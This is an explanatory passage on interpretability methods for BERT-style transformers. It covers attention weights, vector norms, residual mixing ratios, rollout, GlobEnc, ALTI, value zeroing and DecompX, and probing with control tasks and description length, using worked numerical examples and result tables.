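The simplest score for what token $j$ contributes to token $i$ is its attention weight, averaged over the heads:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12}a_{ij}^h$$

One can also look at each attention head separately. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports heads that attend to [SEP] and similar markers, to tokens at a fixed distance, or broadly to the whole sentence. A few heads link verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners with high accuracy.

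However, Brunner and colleagues showed that different attention weights can give exactly the same head output. Suppose the transformed vectors of three tokens have one number each: 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) all give an output of 1, although the middle token's weight ranges from 0 to 1. In BERT-base, a head's value vectors have 64 numbers, so the output puts at most 64 conditions on the weights. The rule that the weights add up to 1 is one more condition. With 66 or more tokens, infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output.

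*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this analysis ignores that the head computes its weights from queries and keys. The size of the key vectors therefore also limits which weights are possible, and the head may be unable to produce some of the alternatives. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) still considers the problem real for fairly long inputs.

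Brunner and colleagues' remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. In the example, all three sets reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4), which again gives 1. These numbers sum to 0.6, so they are no longer shares of a whole. The 2024 paper proposes a different correction that keeps them as shares.

### The length of what arrives

An attention weight only says how much a head multiplies a vector by. The result also depends on how long that vector is. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the weighted, transformed vector:

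$$N_{ij}=\lVert z_{ij}\rVert,\qquad z_{ij}=\sum_{h=1}^{12}a_{ij}^h\,v_j^hW_O^h$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is everything token $i$ receives from token $j$ in one block. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and "cat" a weight of 0.1. If the transformed vector of [SEP] has length 0.1 and that of "cat" has length 5, their contributions have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. "Cat" therefore contributes more than five times as much as [SEP], even though its weight is only a ninth as large.

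Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar effect in BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. In the head with the most variation, the lengths of the transformed vectors ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For [SEP], weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave it a large weight tended to give it a short vector. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

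This helps explain why so many heads attend to [SEP]. A head's weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT then puts the weight on [SEP], which is present in every input, to avoid adding anything. They had found that changing the size of these weights hardly affects masked-word prediction. Their explanation also fits the short vectors, since a large weight on a short vector adds little. Researchers now often call such a token an attention sink.

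Common words also have short transformed vectors. A word's frequency rank (1 for the most common word) had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A map of attention weights therefore exaggerates the role of words such as "the".

Multiplying by length doesn't solve the problem that Brunner and colleagues raised. In an example like theirs, the contributions would be (0, 0.4, 0.6), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which still differ even though the output is the same.

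### The token's own vector

The residual connection adds the token's old vector to the attention output. Suppose the token that attends to [SEP] and "cat" gives itself no attention, and its old vector has length 16. The contributions from [SEP] and "cat" have a combined length of at most 0.59, which they reach if they point in the same direction. The share from other tokens is then at most 0.59 / (0.59 + 16) = 3.6%, whereas it would be 100% if calculated from the attention weights alone.

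Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, turned this comparison into an exact calculation. Once the standard deviation of the full sum is known, normalisation can be applied to each part separately:

$$u_i=\sum_j u_{ij}+\text{constants},\qquad u_{ij}=g_i\!\left(z_{ij}+\mathbf{1}[i=j]\,x_i\right),\qquad g_i(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma_i}$$

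Here $\mu(z)$ is the mean of the numbers in $z$, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the whole vector $x_i+\mathrm{Attn}_i$, and $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 for the token itself and 0 otherwise. The share from context is the mixing ratio:

$$r_i=\frac{\bigl\lVert\sum_{j\neq i}u_{ij}\bigr\rVert}{\bigl\lVert\sum_{j\neq i}u_{ij}\bigr\rVert+\lVert u_{ii}\rVert}$$

These are the average ratios on the same Wikipedia passages:

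| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the transformed vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual counted as half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths and residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, residual and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual connection makes by far the largest difference. The ratio is stable across training runs, averaging 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over 25 BERT-base models trained with different seeds. It varies more with model size: it was 37.3% in the two-block BERT-tiny and 14.9% in the 24-block BERT-large.

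The ratio is highest in the early layers and tends to fall with depth. Its rank correlation with layer number was −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. In the middle and late layers of BERT-base, tokens overall took 15–20% from context while [MASK] took 19–30%, which makes sense because BERT can only predict a masked word from context. Common words also took a larger share from context than rare ones in BERT-base, but this relation disappeared or reversed in the smaller BERTs. The BERT-base result fits Ethayarajh's finding that the vectors of "the", "of" and "to" vary especially strongly between contexts.

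Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that a block mostly preserves a token's vector, but context still accumulates from block to block. If each of 12 blocks keeps 81.2% of the old vector, the share of the final vector that has never passed through another token is $0.812^{12}$, or 8%. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) similarly objects that the vector preserved by the residual connection at layer 9 already contains context from the previous eight blocks, so Kobayashi's ratio counts that context as the token's own information.

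The calculation is simpler for ModernBERT because it has no normalisation after the addition. The parts are $x_i$ and the $z_{ij}$, with the value vectors computed from the normalised copies. But the running vector can grow with depth, which would lower the mixing ratio in late layers even if attention added as much as before. In blocks with a 128-token window, tokens outside the window contribute exactly zero.

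### Products across layers

A score for one block relates a token to the vectors at the previous layer, which are already mixtures. To trace a vector back to the input tokens, one has to combine the blocks. Attention rollout, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies their matrices:

$$R^\ell=\hat A^\ell\,\hat A^{\ell-1}\cdots\hat A^1,\qquad \hat A=\tfrac12A+\tfrac12I$$

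The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Suppose that in block 1, "bear" gets 20% of its vector from "door", and "door" keeps 60% of its own. In block 2, "bear" keeps 70% of its vector and gets 30% from "door". The input token "door" contributes to "bear" by two paths, for a total share of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 32%.

The same paper proposes attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from one token to another. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the text length, compared with the square for rollout.

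Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection always contribute half each, far from the 18.8% measured in BERT-base. It also only adds up shares. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies rollout to transformers for regression, explicitly treats the results as describing how attention passes information along, not how the vectors change.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, kept the product but replaced the attention weights with measured lengths. They also included the normalisation at the end of each block. They left out the direct contribution of the feed-forward network, because its GELU can't be split exactly into one part per token. To test each step, they fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks and compared the scores of the input tokens for the final [CLS] vector with gradient saliency. Saliency estimates how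 much each input embedding matters to the classifier's answer from the slope of the output. These are the average rank correlations:

| Score, multiplied across layers | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, half residual (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths and residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
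| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The drop after the first normalisation is striking. Modarressi and colleagues found that the outlier weights in a block's two normalisations counteract each other, so a measure that includes only the first contains a distortion that the block later undoes. This is a reason not to use the 2021 scores to rank tokens. The distortion matters less for the mixing ratio, which is 22.3% without the normalisation and 18.8% with it.

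On SST-2, the correlation reached 0.74 by layer 6 and only 0.77 by layer 12, so the ranking of the input tokens seems to settle in the first half of the model. No single layer's scores had a correlation above 0.41, which is good evidence for combining the layers.

A length, however, ignores direction, and outlier dimensions can dominate it. ALTI, from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead measures how close each part is to the complete vector $u_i$:

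$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert u_i\rVert_1-\lVert u_i-u_{ij}\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k\max\left(0,\ \lVert u_i\rVert_1-\lVert u_i-u_{ik}\rVert_1\right)}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which gives outliers less influence than squaring the coordinates would. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of $c_{ij}$ across layers.

For example, the parts (4, 1) and (−1, 1) add up to (3, 2). The sum has size 5, and the parts are at distances 2 and 5 from the sum. Their scores are therefore 3 and 0, so the first token gets 100% and the second gets 0%. By Euclidean length, the shares would be 74% and 26%. The 0% score is a weakness, because the second token did change the result from (4, 1) to (3, 2).

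Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by erasure. They removed the highest-ranked 5 to 50% of tokens from a text and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. They also kept only those tokens and measured the fall again. A good ranking gives a large fall in the first test and a small one in the second. These are the results for fine-tuned BERT models:

| Method | Reviews: tokens removed | Reviews: only these kept | Verb agreement: tokens removed | Verb agreement: only these kept |
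|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

Integrated gradients is a saliency method that averages the gradient over many steps from a blank input to the real one. ALTI outperformed it on both tasks. Most of the gain came from measuring closeness to the sum rather than measuring length, which raised the first score on reviews from 0.134 to 0.300. Changing the type of distance added only 0.017.

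Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, although it had been essential to GlobEnc. This may be because the complete vector and its largest part share the outlier values, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the distortion.

### Value zeroing

None of these scores includes what the feed-forward network does with the incoming information. Value zeroing, the method that *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces, handles this by running the block twice. The second time, it sets token $j$'s value vectors to zero in every head, and then compares the outputs:

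$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\left(x_i'^{\,\neg j},\,x_i'\right)$$

Here $x_i'$ is the normal output for token $i$ and $x_i'^{\,\neg j}$ is the output without token $j$'s values. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. This matters because removing the token completely would redistribute its attention weight among the remaining tokens. In the earlier example, removing [SEP] would raise the weight of "cat" from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution from 0.5 to 5, so most of the change in the output would come from "cat". The method runs each block one extra time per token, so a 20-token text needs about as much computing as 20 extra forward passes.

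The paper tested the method on sentences where one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the cue word "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time, so a good measure of token mixing should show that BERT used the cue. Raw attention weights identified the cue less well than random numbers did, and value zeroing identified it best.

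Two further tests compared the scores with a probe and with the effect of blanking out each input token. The probe predicted singular or plural from the vector of [MASK]. These are the rank correlations for BERT without fine-tuning:

| Score | With the probe's results across layers | With the effect of blanking out a token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Lengths | 0.52 | 0.19 |
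| Lengths and residual | −0.35 | 0.03 |
| Lengths, residual and first normalisation | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The first column uses each layer's own scores, and the second combines the layers by rollout.

The comparison with the probe is weak evidence because the probe's results improve steadily with depth, as number information that arrives at layer 4 is still there at layer 8. Any score that rises with depth will therefore correlate well with the probe's results, whether or not it identifies the layers where the information arrives. Comparing the scores with the probe's improvement at each layer would be fairer. Value zeroing has the highest correlation in the second column, but 0.26 is modest.

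The cue-word test also treats the residual connection differently from the GlobEnc test. When a score includes the residual, most of the total goes to [MASK] itself and little is left for the cue. Value zeroing keeps the residual in place during both runs, so its scores mainly compare the context tokens with one another. Value zeroing can't replace the mixing ratio as a measure of how much a token keeps of its old vector.

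The cosine in the formula is also a concern, because outlier dimensions dominate cosines in BERT. Repeating the measurement with standardised vectors would show whether the ranking depends on these dimensions.

*Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) extended value zeroing to speech models. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) used it to compare several cues in one text and scaled the scores to add up to 1. Scaling makes texts easier to compare but removes information about the total amount of mixing. For example, scores of 0.002 and 0.001 become 67% and 33%, as do scores of 0.2 and 0.1.

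### Decomposing the vector itself

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each contribution to one number before they combine the layers, so opposite contributions can't cancel. If "cat" adds (3, 0) to a token in one block and (−3, 0) in a later one, the two vectors sum to zero, but these methods assign a positive number to each.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. They split each token's vector into one part per input token and pass the parts through the model without merging them between layers:

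$$x_i^\ell=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^\ell$$

Attention and the residual connection act on each part separately, and normalisation splits as before. The GELU is harder to split, but a simple method is to multiply every part of its input by the same factor, $\mathrm{GELU}(z)/z$. If $z$ = 0.5 is the sum of 3 from one token and −2.5 from another, GELU gives 0.35, the factor is 0.69, and the parts become 2.07 and −1.73. These parts add up correctly, but the division is a convention. Removing the second token's part would raise the result from 0.35 to 3.00, a change of 2.65 rather than 1.73.

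In its last step, DecompX converts the parts into values for the model's prediction, so it doesn't need their lengths. Modarressi and colleagues report that it consistently did better than earlier gradient-based and vector-based methods in standard tests of faithfulness. The value zeroing paper predates DecompX, so its comparison doesn't show which of the two methods is better.

### How much arrived and what it carried

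A contribution score measures how much a token adds to a representation, but not what information it adds. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents grammatical number and the second represents topic. "Pictures" could add (0.5, 0) to [MASK], which is information about number, or (0, 0.5), which is information about topic. Both vectors have length 0.5, so a score based on length would be the same in either case.

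A small contribution can also determine a classifier's output if the classifier uses only the coordinate that the contribution changes. To find out what information a token contributed, one can save the vectors $z_{ij}$ instead of their lengths and compare them between "The picture of Martha" and "The pictures of Martha", or train a probe on them.

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, looked at which tokens hold a given kind of information. At each layer of BERT-base, they averaged a sentence's token vectors, leaving out [CLS], and trained a classifier on the average. Then they used gradients to compute how much each token's vector contributed to the correct answer.

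- **Position.** A probe for sentence length was right 91% of the time at the first layer and 44% at the last. In the higher layers it relied mostly on [SEP] and the full stop. On t-SNE maps, the vectors of these two tokens still formed patterns by position in the final layers, whereas those of "the" and "and" did not.
- **Number and tense.** Probes for whether the object is singular or plural and whether the main verb is past or present stayed above 82% at every layer. The piece "##s" was among the most important tokens for both, "##ed" for tense, and "a" and "an" for number. After the first few layers, the plural "##s" of nouns and the present-tense "##s" of verbs formed separate clusters.
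- **Word order.** When two neighbouring words changed places, the probe relied mainly on those two words. When two clauses changed places, as in "i cut myself and the glass broke", the vector of "and" changed much more than those of the other words.

[SEP] can hold position information and still contribute little to other tokens, because attention doesn't necessarily pass on everything a vector contains. The result for length is also partly built into the task, because [SEP] comes last and its position embedding therefore reveals the sentence's length at layer 0. BERT's training makes [SEP] keep this information through more layers than other tokens do.

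The finding about "##s" applies only to words that the tokenizer splits. "Works" is a single token, so its own vector must carry the tense. Mohebbi and colleagues found that single-token words like this lay close to the matching "##s" cluster, which suggests that BERT represents number and tense similarly whether or not the word is split.

Repeating the gradient analysis with probes trained on a tenth of the data gave token scores that had average correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 with the originals, so the scores don't depend much on the size of the training set. The scores still describe what the probe uses, which may differ from what BERT uses.

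A simpler explanation for the result may be that "and" changes because its neighbours change, not because the sentence becomes odd. When the clauses swap, "and" gets new neighbours on both sides, while most other words keep theirs. Swapping clauses that make sense in either order, such as "he sang and she danced", would test this. If "and" changes just as much there, the change reflects its new neighbours.

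## Training a probe at each layer and checking it

Training a probe, such as a part-of-speech classifier, on the frozen vectors at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. The curve is hard to interpret because accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on BERT.

### The procedure

1. Choose the property and its labels before looking at any layer. For part of speech, these could be the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank.
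2. Split the sentences into training, validation and test sets. Then hold out some word types as well (a type is a distinct word, so all copies of "the" are one type). Remove their tokens from the probe's training data, and report test accuracy separately for seen and held-out words.
3. Standardise each layer's coordinates, using means and standard deviations from the training tokens.
4. Train the same kind of probe on all 13 sets of vectors, and choose its settings on the validation set.
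5. Repeat with at least five random seeds for the probe.
6. Plot the average for each layer next to the same curve for the controls, with intervals from resampling whole sentences.

Standardising matters because many probes use weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the vectors at one layer are half as long as those at another, the probe needs weights twice as large to produce the same scores, and the penalty is four times as high. The probe could then do worse at that layer only because its vectors are shorter.

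When two layers have close scores, the random seed can change which one scores higher. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model with two contextual layers. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%. With another, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%. Their test set had 56,684 tokens, so resampling tokens would give an interval of about ±0.13 points around each score, but it would not measure the variation between seeds. The most useful number for comparing two layers is the difference between their scores on the same sentences with the same seeds.

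### Linear classifiers, small networks and edge probes

A linear probe for 45 tags on BERT-base has 34,605 parameters. A small network adds a hidden layer:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)\right)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With 1,000 hidden units, this probe has about 814,000 parameters and can use combinations of coordinates that a linear probe can't.

That flexibility can also cause errors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared the mistakes of the two kinds of probe on ELMo. The network probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but it often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag is singular. They suspect that it combined separate signs of plurality and of a proper name, in which case the combination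 came from the probe and not from ELMo.

An edge probe predicts a property of a span of tokens, or a relation between two spans. Given "the bear" and "waited", for example, it might have to answer "subject". The version that Voita and Titov used first passes each token's vector through a learned linear map $P$, then takes a weighted average over the span $s$:

$$r_s=\sum_{k\in s}\alpha_k\,Px_k$$

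The weights $\alpha_k$ are positive, sum to 1 and come from a learned score for each token. The probe concatenates the two span vectors and feeds them to a small network. The same design works for part of speech (one span), phrase type, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether "they" refers to "the followers"). Because the probe learns its own weights, there is also no need to choose between a word's first piece, last piece and average.

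The edge probe receives only the vectors within its spans, so any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. A long span weakens this guarantee because the probe can combine information from several tokens itself.

Coenen and colleagues trained probes on attention weights instead of vectors. For each pair of tokens in BERT-base, they collected the weights from all 12 heads in all 12 layers, which gave 144 numbers. A linear classifier used these numbers to predict whether the two words had a direct grammatical link. It was right 85.8% of the time, on data where half of the pairs were linked. A second classifier predicted which of 30 types of link a pair had, with 71.9% accuracy.

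### The structural probe

A dependency tree connects each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "the bear waited", "the" depends on "bear" and "bear" depends on "waited", so the distance from "the" to "waited" is 2.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether one linear map $B$ could turn BERT's vectors into points whose squared distances match these tree distances in every sentence:

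$$d_B(x_i,x_j)^2=\lVert B(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2$$

Training chooses $B$ to minimise the average error, where $d_T$ is the tree distance and $n$ the number of words in the sentence:

$$\min_B\ \sum_{\text{sentences}}\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}\left|d_T(i,j)-d_B(x_i,x_j)^2\right|$$

Suppose "the" is at (0, 1, 5), "bear" at (0, 0, −3) and "waited" at (1, 0, 2), and the third coordinate has nothing to do with grammar. A map $B$ that keeps only the first two coordinates gives these squared distances:

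| Pair | Tree distance | Raw vectors | After $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, bear | 1 | 65 | 1 |
| bear, waited | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| the, waited | 2 | 11 | 2 |

Linking the words so that the total length of the links is as small as possible produces a tree. Applying $B$ to the vectors first gives the correct tree. With the raw vectors, the same method would link "the" to "waited", and one of the two links would be wrong.

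The standard score is the share of correct links, called UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score). Hewitt and Manning also reported the rank correlation between true and predicted distances. These are the results on the Penn Treebank:

| Vectors | UUAS | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next, without a probe | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's embeddings, before any context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
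| Untrained recurrent layer on those embeddings | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

A similar probe matched the squared length of $Bx_i$ to a word's depth in the tree, and these depths give the direction of the links. At BERT-base's layer 7, it identified the top word of the tree in 88.0% of sentences. Accuracy stopped improving once $B$ had 64 to 128 rows, so the map can discard most of the 768 dimensions.

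The baselines show that this probe can't learn to parse from just any informative vectors, but they come from ELMo, which has a different architecture. A BERT with random weights would be a closer comparison for the BERT results.

### Why squared distances suit trees

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones but did not establish why. Coenen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In "she gave him soup", the other three words all depend on "gave", so in the parse tree each is at distance 1 from "gave" and distance 2 from the other two. With plain distances, two points that are each 1 away from "gave" and 2 away from each other must lie on exactly opposite sides of it. Three points can't all be opposite one another, so no arrangement fits these distances in any number of dimensions.

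Squared distances make this easy. If "gave" is at (0, 0, 0) and the other words are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each dependent is at squared distance 1 from "gave" and 2 from the other dependents. The same method works for any tree. Each word below the top one is a step of length 1 from the word it depends on, and every step is at right angles to all the others. A path of $m$ links has $m$ perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between its ends is $m$. A tree of $n$ words needs $n-1$ dimensions.

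The steps can even be random, because random directions in many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the squared length of a path of four random steps is typically within 0.2 of 4. So a model could build an approximate tree without coordinating the steps across the whole sentence.

This makes squared distance a natural choice, but it doesn't prove that BERT builds its vectors this way. Coenen and colleagues applied the probe's map to vectors from layer 16 of BERT-large and measured the squared length of the links. The average ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the type of link, whereas in an exact tree every link would have a squared length of 1.

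### The same vectors with a different training goal

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the map $B$ but trained it with a standard parsing method. The structural probe tries to get every distance right. Their parser only tries to get the tree right, by comparing the total length of the true links with that of the links it would choose itself:

$$L=\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{true tree}}d_B(x_i,x_j)-\min_{\text{trees}}\ \sum_{(i,j)\in\text{tree}}d_B(x_i,x_j)$$

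Suppose the predictions for the three pairs in the table of distances are 1.3, 0.8 and 1.6. The structural probe's error is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4)/9 = 0.1. The parser's error is zero because the two shortest links are the correct ones.

On the final layer of multilingual BERT, the parser recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages and scored 11.1 points higher in English, but the probe had the better distance correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed the distances from each method's predicted tree, the average difference in correlation shrank to 0.0006.

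Both methods used the same vectors and the same number of weights, so the 11.1-point difference comes entirely from the training goal. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS because researchers understand it better. A UUAS of 79.8 reflects both BERT and the probe, so it doesn't measure the amount of syntax in BERT alone.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible enough probe with enough data can learn almost any task if the vectors identify the words. High accuracy on part-of-speech tagging may therefore mean that BERT arranges words by part of speech, or only that the probe has memorised a tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise.

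For part of speech, one gives every word type a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "bear" gets "preposition", every "bear" in the corpus is a preposition, whatever the sentence. The same kind of probe then trains on these labels. Selectivity is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on control labels}$$

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the same recipe. These are Hewitt and Liang's results for layer 1 of ELMo:

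| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. A probe limited to rank 10 first compresses each vector to 10 numbers. Weight decay and less training data also raised selectivity, but only at some settings. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, didn't help the networks on this task.

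When predicting which word each word depends on, networks scored higher than the simplest probe (92.3% against 89.0%), but the network with one hidden layer scored even higher on the control task (93.0%). Hewitt and Liang don't rule networks out, because some of this information may need a network to extract, but they recommend considering selectivity when choosing the network's settings.

A probe can predict control labels only for words in its training data. On held-out words, its control-task accuracy is no better than guessing, so selectivity has to be measured on words seen in training. Accuracy on held-out words is a separate check.

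Random labels should be assigned according to whatever feature the probe might use as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on GPT-style models to predict whether a vector from a chain of reasoning leads to a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, which makes position a possible shortcut, so one control gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Position is also a shortcut for a probe that distinguishes subjects from objects in BERT, so similar controls would be more informative there than giving each word a random label.

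When the property is a number, such as depth in a tree, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares errors instead of accuracies. It shuffles the targets, trains the probe on them ten times, and averages the control errors:

$$\text{error reduction}=1-\frac{\text{error on real targets}}{\text{error on shuffled targets}}$$

An error of 2 on the real targets and 5 on the shuffled ones gives 0.6.

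### When accuracy and selectivity disagree

Take ELMo's first contextual layer as layer A and its second as layer B. Hewitt and Liang trained the same linear probe on both, and on an untrained recurrent layer:

| Vectors | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer B | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Layer A has higher accuracy, but layer B has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer A, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses word identity to guess the tag. If so, layer A's 0.6-point lead in accuracy would not be evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

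Layer B doesn't necessarily represent part of speech better either. Its selectivity is 5.4 points higher only because word identity is harder to read there. Control accuracy is 6.0 points lower, and real accuracy is also 0.6 points lower. In a more extreme case, real accuracy might fall from 97 to 90 while control accuracy falls from 71 to 50. Selectivity would then rise from 26 to 40 even though part of speech had become harder to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors genuinely encode the property, but this reads too much into selectivity when comparing layers. Plotting the real and control curves separately is safer.

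*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points less than on real part-of-speech tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy is due to the probe alone, since a control label depends on which word it is and the vectors carry that information.

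### Description length

Voita and Titov measure how much effort it takes to learn the labels, in bits. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits them in blocks. For the first block, neither side has learned anything, so each label costs $\log_2K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and its predictions make the next block cheaper to send. They retrain after each block. The total is the online code length:

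$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{k=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2p_{\theta_i}(y_k\mid x_k)$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of tokens sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ tokens. A label takes 1 bit to send if the probe gives it a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if the probability is 1/4.

Suppose there are 16 tokens, each a noun or a verb, and the probe gives the correct label these probabilities at two layers:

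| Tokens sent | Probe trained on | Layer C: probability | Bits | Layer D: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 tokens | 0.6 | 1.47 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 tokens | 0.8 | 1.29 | 0.6 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 8 tokens | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | | 5.35 | | 7.54 |

Without a probe, the 16 labels would take 16 bits to encode. The probes end up equally good, so an ordinary accuracy curve could show no difference between the layers. The code for layer C is shorter because its probe learned the rule from fewer examples.

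In practice, Voita and Titov retrained the probe after 0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50%. These are their results for ELMo with a network of two hidden layers, with code lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control | Code, part of speech | Code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
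| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, because the embedding identifies the word but not its use in the sentence. However, the random labels take 75% more bits to encode. Across ten probe settings at this layer, the real labels always had the shorter code, but accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight.

Code length also helps explain why accuracy and selectivity disagree. Part of speech has a shorter code at layer 1 than at layer 2, so it is easier to learn at layer 1, which is consistent with the accuracy results. The control labels have a much longer code at layer 2, which fits the explanation that word identity is harder to read there.

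A second method, the variational code, adds the length of the code for the probe's weights to the length of the code for the labels. Training also prunes the probe. At layer 0, the two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 33 and 49 units for part of speech, and to 214 and 137 for the control task. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence from 2018 that variational codes are often much longer than necessary. Voita and Titov found that the two methods agreed. The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times. The code lengths depend on the probe, the block sizes and the amount of data, so these must be the same at every layer.

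### Layer 0 and random weights as baselines

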